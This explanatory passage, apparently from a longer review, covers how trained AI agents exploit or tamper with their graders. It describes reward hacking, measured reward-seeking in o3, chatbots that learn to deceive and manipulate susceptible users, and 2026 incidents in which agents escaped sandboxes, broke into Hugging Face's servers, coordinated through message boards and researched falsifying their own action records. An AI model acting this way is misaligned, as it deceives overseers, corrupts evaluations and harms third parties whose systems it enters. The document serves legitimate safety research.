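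*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) relies more on isolation. It installs each new program in the software that would use it in practice and measures how quickly the whole system answers requests. The timer and the accuracy check run as separate programs with their own memory, which the tested code cannot reach. The paper concludes that this neutralises attacks on the scoring environment.

If the separation holds, the program being tested cannot interfere directly with the timer, and restriction has succeeded in that respect. The program must still be able to affect the measured time, but the only obvious way to do so is to make the system answer faster. GPU speed suits this approach unusually well because a separate clock can measure almost exactly what the designers want.

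Outside GPU programming, coding agents have exploited their graders without any training on the benchmark. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. It observed misaligned behaviour in all three and explicit reward hacking in Codex and Claude Code. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that frontier models exploited the evaluation machinery on difficult but realistic tasks in making software faster. The models cheated without being given contradictory requirements, which some researchers had used to make cheating the only way to pass.

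OpenAI's o3 came up repeatedly. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported unusually high rates of reward hacking on its research-engineering benchmark, especially by o3. Researchers were later able to study saved copies of o3 from different points in its training.

### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

The genetic algorithm selected circuits for their fitness over 5,000 generations, but nothing in the resulting circuit's 32 cells represented the fitness formula or a goal of maximising it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that something similar is true of reinforcement learning, with the slogan "reward is not the optimisation target". Reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, so the resulting agent may do highly rewarded things without wanting reward or having any notion of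 it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. It still ran to the right when the coin was somewhere else, so it had learned neither to do the task nor to pursue reward.

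Tampering can come from the same kind of learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, gives the example of a model that habitually tells the test software to skip difficult tests and may never reason about how its work is scored. So even if Turner's point holds for every trained agent, agents could still tamper with their graders.

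Whether an agent skips tests out of habit or because it wants a high score matters a great deal for sandboxes. If engineers discover the habit and make skipping tests impossible, an agent with only that habit will keep trying and failing, with no further harm to the scoring, while an agent that wants a high score will look for another way to get one. Højmark and colleagues make the related point that an agent tracking its grader would put its effort elsewhere if it came to believe that the tests no longer determined its reward.

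The difference between the two agents is smaller during training, because the algorithm will reinforce any other loophole that either one stumbles on. Layzell's search, for example, still found a way to use signals from nearby PCs after the scoring rule excluded mains hum. Turner's argument therefore gives more reason to rely on a restriction after training has ended, when nothing reinforces newly found loopholes.

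### Changing what a model believes about its grader

It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it pursues reward, because a model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever its grader rewards will act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what the model believed. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

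The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that presented a claim about what the grader rewards as true. Putting the claim in the prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model may disbelieve an implausible statement there, or treat it as a test and answer accordingly. The documents never showed an AI model acting on the claim, so that the model couldn't simply imitate what it had read.

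Their first attempts changed beliefs about one party at a time, which gave misleading results. They trained a test model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which a fictional European law required a certain style of code. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. They therefore couldn't tell from a change in behaviour whom the model was trying to please.

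The final method sets two parties against each other. In one copy of the model, the documents say that the grader prefers a feature f, such as double quotation marks, and that the developer prefers the opposite. In the other copy the preferences are reversed. The measure is

gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the developer prefers f

A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the other party. A model that ignored both would have a gap of about zero, whichever style of quotation marks it tended to use.

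To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version's largest gaps favoured the party it had been trained to please. The researchers also tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had trained in the same way. This matched Redwood's impression of how strongly each model had learned to exploit its tests.

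They then applied the method to saved copies of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the developer, so the later copies had not just become more obedient to everyone.

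One experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could complete its task only with that tool. Some copies of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
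|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two in the earlier copy and by nearly 70 in the late one. The late copy already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before reading any documents, so it was the belief that honesty pays that changed its behaviour. This suggests that its honesty depended on that belief. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

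These experiments gave the model no way to alter its grader, so its broken promises show something closer to a motive for tampering than tampering itself. On tests designed to detect reward-seeking, however, copies of o3 searched for the grader and read it in up to a third of samples. In one transcript, which the researchers say they picked for effect, the model found a grading script in its sandbox and added irrelevant code because the script checked for it.

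Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from the internal activity of other models. A monitor that reads this activity in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model earned less reward in training. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that trained models have no use for a concept of reward.

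In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported a first attempt to repeat the main result on a different model. The method did not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this to overturn the original finding, but it is evidence against any claim that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks always produces reward-seeking.

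### Why training might favour an interest in the grader

Both results would make sense if reward-seeking depends on the details of training, and several groups have begun to work out how. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how traits spread during reinforcement learning. In its simplest form it is

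Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 for an attempt that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, so its average z̄ is the share of attempts with the trait. The weight that training gives to an attempt is w, and its average is w̄. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if attempts with the trait tend to get more weight.

Suppose a coding agent looks for the grading script in 20 per cent of its attempts. Those attempts pass 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent, so the average pass rate is 44 per cent. If training weighted attempts in proportion to how often they pass, the share that look for the script would rise to (0.2 × 0.6)/0.44, or about 27 per cent. After ten such rounds with the same pass rates, it would be above 90 per cent. Real training takes much smaller steps in the same direction.

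The calculation does not depend on why attempts that open the script pass more often. Reading the script may help, or thorough attempts may open more files of every kind, including the script, and pass because they are thorough. The habit of opening the script spreads in either case, which is what Soubki and colleagues mean by hitchhiking. Their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with the same kind of group comparison that Du and colleagues use.

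This fits Turner's account of training quite well, since a trait can spread without the agent pursuing anything. But the trait that spreads could also be the tendency to think about the grader. There is reason to expect that tendency to spread, because working out what the grader rewards can help on almost any task, while a trick that works on one kind of task earns reward only there. Højmark and colleagues give this as one reason to expect more reward-seeking as developers scale up reinforcement learning.

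*Physics of RL* puts the idea into a simplified mathematical model, in which reward-seeking is initially a rare way of reasoning and competes with behaviours that earn reward without considering it. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to win. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety of training by about the same factor. Real models may not behave this way, but the result shows how Turner and his critics could both be right about different training runs.

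In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations introduce a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and test it on several training set-ups. They say the discussion of how traits spread currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would give the two sides common ground. The dispute over Turner's slogan, for example, began as an argument about what reinforcement learning does in general. The useful question now is which kinds of training, and how much of them, make a model care about its grader.

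Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour equally, because each leads to behaviour that training reinforces. According to the paper, it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because techniques such as inoculation prompting narrow the difference between what developers intend and what training rewards.

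Turner is right that an agent can earn a high reward without pursuing reward, as the coin-collecting agent shows. But the slogan now looks wrong as a prediction about all trained agents, because the late copy of o3 behaved very differently depending on what it believed its grader wanted. The earlier copy's behavior varied much less. Given the Olmo result, it is still unclear how common this is.

### From the routes found to the routes that exist

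The circuits and the GPU programs show that optimisers find routes that competent engineers missed, and that they can do so without having any goal that involves the grader. It is harder to say how often this happens, because people tend to write up graders that failed and seldom write about benchmarks that nobody has managed to exploit. The rates in this literature come from graders that had known flaws or whose flaws had only recently been fixed.

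Finding no hacks is only weak evidence that hacking is impossible. If the audit of 453 GPU programs had found none, and the judges had missed none, we could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 0.7 per cent. That limit would apply only to programs written by those five models for those problems. A stronger model writes different programs, and reinforcement learning would make any rare exploit that remained more common.

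The broken graders also don't show that every grader can be broken, because each failure had a particular cause that engineers could remove once they knew about it. Examples include an aerial on a circuit board and a timer that the code being timed could access.

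## Experiments in which people supply the reward

Engineers made some of the GPU benchmarks safer by putting the timer where the tested program couldn't reach it. They can't put a human rater out of the agent's reach, because the rater has to read what the agent writes. They can still restrict the agent to producing text or choosing which item to show somebody. An agent like this has no access to files or networks, so any influence it has on its reward comes mainly through people.

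### Training a chatbot on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then used the updated chatbot in the next round.

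They chose four settings in which users might reward bad behaviour:

| Setting | What won approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking | A trouble-free booking, although the booking tool returned an error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A good experience after trying something risky | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
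| Politics | Agreement with the user | To agree with any view, however extreme |

The chatbot mostly behaved well before this training, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking case is the closest to tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it. The user couldn't see the error message and had to rely on the chatbot's account, so a false account broke the assumption that ratings reflect what happened. The therapy case is closer to gaming, because the users got what they asked for and rated it accordingly.

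In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied how many users rewarded harmful encouragement. When only 2 per cent did, the chatbot learned to recognise these easily influenced users from their background information, and it gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This policy earns the most reward because each group gets the responses it rewards. It is also hard to detect. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with an easily influenced user, and the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were the same as before training.

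Williams and colleagues tried two main safeguards. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even as three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. They also used a language model to remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to discourage people from booking instead. A remark about bad weather at the destination is harmless in most conversations, so a filter is unlikely to remove it.

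Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. When the researchers let a trained chatbot reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user.

These experiments used simulated users instead of real people, and the researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. The results show that training can find and exploit such weaknesses when they exist, but not how common the weaknesses are.

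### Raters before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people recruited for their reading experience had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could test it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

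For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest available tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by running a few simple tests.

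| Task and source of reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

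The models barely became more accurate. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing at random would have given an error rate of 50 per cent, and in the first row the raters ended up doing worse than that. They weren't putting in less effort, since on programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained question-answering model invented or selected evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less when it was wrong. The trained programming model wrote less readable code, so the raters relied more on tests, and some incorrect programs passed every test a rater wrote. In one example, a program from the trained model passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's. The original model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first one.

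When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, and that reinforcement learning doesn't always make errors more convincing.

The raters in the table judged the models after training, so their mistakes didn't feed back into the reward. The models had learned to satisfy imitations of human judgement, and what they learned also won approval from people who had no part in their training. But the raters worked under time limits, and the correct answers came from people who had no limit, so a developer willing to pay for more time could have caught many of the errors without restricting the model.

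### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case with real users. An update to GPT-4o, a model in the company's chatbot ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

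The update included several changes, one of which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. Users' approval was both a reward in training and a test of the trained model. A model that has learned to win approval in the wrong way is likely to pass such a test.

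OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so this case is consistent with the findings of Williams and colleagues but doesn't confirm them. The behaviour was obvious within days, which is evidence against the idea that such influence will go unnoticed. Steering that affected only a small share of users might have taken much longer to find.

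### An agent that only chooses

A recommendation system's only action may be choosing which article to show, and it may be scored on how accurately it predicts what people will click on. Suppose it predicts correctly 90 per cent of the time for half its users and 50 per cent of the time for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 70 per cent. If it drives the second group away, its accuracy rises to 90 per cent, although it has become no better at predicting anyone's clicks.

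Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study this effect, in which an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. They built a simple simulation of a news service. At each step, a user arrives, the system chooses which kind of article to put at the top, and the user clicks on one. They assumed that seeing a topic makes users more interested in it, and that users who like the top article come back more often.

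The researchers compared ordinary training, which adjusts the system after each click, with population-based training. Population-based training runs 20 systems at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. It produced accurate predictions sooner but also changed the users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience was usually a single type of user.

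The users' susceptibility was built into the simulation, so the finding is about the training method. Population-based training selects whole systems by how well they are doing at the end of each interval, so it can give a recommendation credit for making a later click easier to predict, which ordinary training does not do. The system had the same permitted actions and was scored the same way under both methods.

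Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the systems between separate copies of the environment, so that one system's changes to its users would mostly benefit another. This worked well in two very simple test problems but not in the simulated news service.

### Which version of a person should count

These experiments treat a person's wishes as fixed enough to show when an agent has distorted them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider what happens when wishes change and the agent can change them. They write the reward as

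R_θ(s, a, s′)

where θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as s, so the same event may earn different rewards depending on which version of the person judges it.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and values it at −100. After the first exposure he believes them, and values each further one at +100. If he judges each step as it happens, H exposures in a row are worth

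−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Counting inaction as 0, it pays to convert Bob whenever there are more than two steps. The original Bob would never want this, while the converted Bob would want it every time. The mathematics can't settle which of them is right, so the designers have to choose whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so and find a serious weakness in each:

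| Whose judgement counts | Reward used | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | R with θₜ | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| The person at the end | R with the final θ | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | R with θ₀ | It can block a change of mind the person would welcome |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Average of R over those states of mind | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
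| The person at each moment, provided the AI leaves their development unchanged | R with θₜ, under that constraint | It may allow little except doing nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | R with θₜ, current step only | Some harmful influence pays off at once |
| One version chosen by the designers | R with a fixed θ* | Somebody has to justify the choice |
| Every version, none of which may be worse off than without the AI | Total R for each θ | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

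They compare standard training on human feedback to the second row because people rate a response after reading it. If the response changes the rater's mind, the reward depends only on what the rater thinks afterward.

Shortening the period over which the agent counts reward helps in Bob's case, because converting him doesn't increase the agent's total reward within two steps, but it makes clickbait worse. A misleading headline gets a click immediately but loses the reader's trust later, so an agent that ignores the future has no reason to avoid it.

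Carroll and colleagues also point out that the influence can seem desirable if the same numbers are given a different story. If Bob were learning to enjoy exercise, for instance, many people would side with the later Bob. A restriction defined only by these numbers couldn't forbid the first kind of influence while allowing the second.

### How far a conversation can move people

Persuasion experiments provide some evidence of how easily an AI system influences real people, which simulations can't establish. Most of these experiments measure political opinions, so they are only indirect evidence about ratings.

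*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with about 77,000 participants. Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate. Model size mattered less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), puts the gain in persuasion at about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing power.

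Researchers have also tested chatbots on voters. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, reports that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements. In similar experiments during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, the shift was about 10 points.

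*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with competitive debaters and professional canvassers. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions moved opinions by 8.3 points, relative to a chat about an unrelated topic. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It was also more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real money for charity.

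The same study tested limiting the AI to human length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limit, the AI lost its advantage and did exactly as well as debaters who had practised against it. Those debaters were among the best human debaters and still moved opinions by nearly 10 points. The limit therefore reduced the AI's influence considerably but did not remove it.

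Giving a rating is a behaviour, and changing a person's opinion may not change their behaviour to the same extent. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose one of five books. Between 22.4 and 61.1 per cent chose a sponsored book, depending on the experimental condition, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random choice.

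In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring ratings. Their chatbots argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and shifted belief substantially in both directions. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against it. A system trained on ratings like these would learn to promote conspiracies. Instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced how well it could promote them.

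The best evidence on the other side is Kalla's (2026) *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by a single openly persuasive conversation. Kalla concludes that earlier experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force users into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the large effects in experiments haven't appeared in real life.

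Unlike Kalla's users, paid raters have the job of reading whatever the agent has written, including its arguments for its own answer. The agent also needs only a better rating for one piece of work, not a change in their politics.

An effect on ratings too small for any rater to notice can still shape the agent, because training compounds it. Suppose a chatbot uses a flattering phrase in 20 per cent of its answers, and 51 per cent of those answers win approval, compared with 50 per cent of the others. If each round of training weights answers by how often they win approval, as in the simple example of the grading script, the phrase will appear in about 64 per cent of answers after 100 rounds.

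### Influence through other people

Raters also form their opinions by talking to colleagues and reading what others write. If an agent's output has reached those people, it can affect a rater who has never seen it. Restricting only the agent's messages to the rater won't prevent this. A sealed room, as in Cohen's boxed design, would keep new messages out during an episode but couldn't undo the effect of what the rater had read beforehand.

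The route is plausible because AI-written text is already common. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts and that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. In 2026 some agents even approached real people during security tests. But for this route to produce reward tampering, each link in a chain has to hold, and the evidence for the later links is much weaker:

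| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI output changes the opinions of people who read it | Measured in large experiments, with much smaller effects when the persuasion was hidden in everyday use |
| Those people pass the influence on | Measured by Costello and colleagues in mock social media posts |
| What they write or say changes a rater's judgement of the agent | Inferred from how people generally form opinions |
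| Training reinforces the agent for causing that change | Inferred, with some support from the simulated news service |

On the second link, Costello and colleagues found that participants who had heard the case against a conspiracy theory wrote noticeably better posts about it, while those who had heard the case for it wrote much the same posts as they would have otherwise. Encouragingly, accurate information spread further than false information in this experiment.

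Influence is also likely to weaken as it passes from person to person. If an agent moved a rater's colleagues by 4 points, and the rater moved a tenth as far, the rater would move by 0.4 points. The total effect on the rater could still be substantial if the agent reached most of the people the rater listens to.

The last link may fail for a different reason. In the training method that Du and colleagues use, an attempt earns credit only for scoring above the average of its group. If an agent's earlier output has made a rater more generous towards everything the agent writes, all the attempts in a group gain the same amount. The average rises equally, so the rater's generosity gives no attempt extra credit. The agent still has an opportunity to tamper, but this kind of training wouldn't teach the agent to use it. Population-based training might, as in the simulated news service, and an agent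 that reasons about its raters and plans over a long period might also use the opportunity.

### Informing, persuading and hiding

An agent that clearly explains a bug also influences its rater, and Krueger and colleagues say they don't want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's preferences. Designers therefore need a standard that separates proper from improper influence.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement through deceit. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a rater who has three minutes. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study could have checked the invented evidence against the passage, but often failed to. The two studies led by Hackenburg both suggest that AI persuades largely by supplying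 a lot of information quickly, which leaves people less chance to inspect it.

People may also be less inclined to test an AI's reasons than a person's. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

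A simpler standard would forbid an agent to reduce what its rater can see, which would rule out concealing a failed booking. But in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove that even an ideal assistant may sometimes have to interfere with what the user observes. Their assistant shares the user's goals exactly, though it may not know what they are. An action counts as interference if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the user more information.

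In one of their examples, a user asks for a list of available versions of a program. Only some of them work with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. It can hide versions from the list but can't send her a message. Its best policy is to hide the versions that won't work, so that she picks from the rest. If the assistant can communicate freely with her, it doesn't need to hide anything. The researchers still expect the problem to arise in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

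Interference can help even when the assistant knows nothing the user couldn't see. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual explains which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the difference between their options looks small. In their simplest case, if the difference looks like u, the user picks the better setting with probability

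1/(1 + e^(−u))

After reading the manual, the user picks correctly 73 per cent of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9 per cent of the time when it is 7, for an average value of 3.86. After reading the summary, the user expects a difference of 4 and picks correctly 98 per cent of the time, for an average value of 3.93, which is slightly better than with the full information.

A ban on withholding information would therefore prohibit both writing the helpful summary and hiding the booking error, because a filter that checks only whether something is missing can't tell them apart. Emmons and colleagues can call their assistant's omission helpful because they assume that the assistant shares the user's goal, whereas the booking chatbot was rewarded for the user's approval.

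## Case reports: training and test environments that failed to hold in 2026

Researchers designed the experiments on flattery and persuasion to bring out bad behaviour. In 2026 agents also got past restrictions in systems that laboratories used for ordinary training and testing, and some broke into other organisations' computers. These cases are messier than experiments, but they involve restrictions that engineers relied on.

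### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off some safeguards that its released products have. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, and OpenAI intended to keep them isolated from one another. However, they could connect to an internal service that supplied software packages.

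OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents turned this service into a message board and a way onto the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI adds in its technical report that these agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also entered an application run by a customer of another cloud company and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

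Accounts of the motive differ somewhat. In its first statement, OpenAI said that the models had looked for secret information they could use to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done and written. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

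According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They kept going because they had read the benchmark's published paper and code, and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues found that agents extensively researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and built working prototypes. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this would be input tampering.

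OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so this work had no effect on the agents' scores. The episode is still good evidence that the agents were interested in the grader. A habit of taking shortcuts would explain why an agent took the flag, but it doesn't easily explain why agents that already had the flag spent days trying to get past a check they wrongly believed the scorer made.

The behaviour seems to have developed in training. OpenAI found that agents in one training run, which contributed to the main model involved, increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. It also found that training then reinforced this. One agent, tasked with recreating a software package, obtained the original through a flaw in the testing interface, submitted a copy and received a high reward.

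### Ten weeks of warnings

The first signs came on 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to get out through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent used the service to leave a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed, and other agents soon found such notes and began writing their own.

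By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity. A security alert on 27 June led to an investigation, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents found a new way out the next day, and OpenAI's monitoring did not reveal the full extent of their activity until 19 July.

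ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This fits Ring and Orseau's calculation, in which an agent that does badly at honest work has the most to gain from tampering.

Some agents refused to take part. One read about the attack on the board, called it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning, and left. A different agent paused because it had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's system, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

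OpenAI's response combined restrictions with changes to training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, stronger sandboxes, and the removal of potentially vulnerable shared services. The company also extended its automated monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The company now also rewards agents in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which gives them less reason to look for a way out.

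### Other escapes, and some that were not escapes

eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that from May onwards, OpenAI agents with web-retrieval tasks posted to a German programming wiki, although the company had meant to let them read the internet but not write to it. They continued after the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents using 3,700 names posted 18,000 messages in six weeks, including test answers and ideas for getting round the sandbox.

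Publishing a test's answers online weakens the test even if nobody tampers with the scorer, because an agent that copies an answer can score higher than one that tries to solve the task and fails.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports similar behaviour on a smaller scale: Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were taking in order to decrypt its answer key.

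Other incidents involved outside systems but had no clear connection to scoring. The Chinese news report *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026) lists three in which Claude entered real third-party systems during Anthropic's security evaluations, and another in which a Meta model under test got into a real website and altered its database. It also says that in August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed 19 unauthorised online actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in ten test runs.

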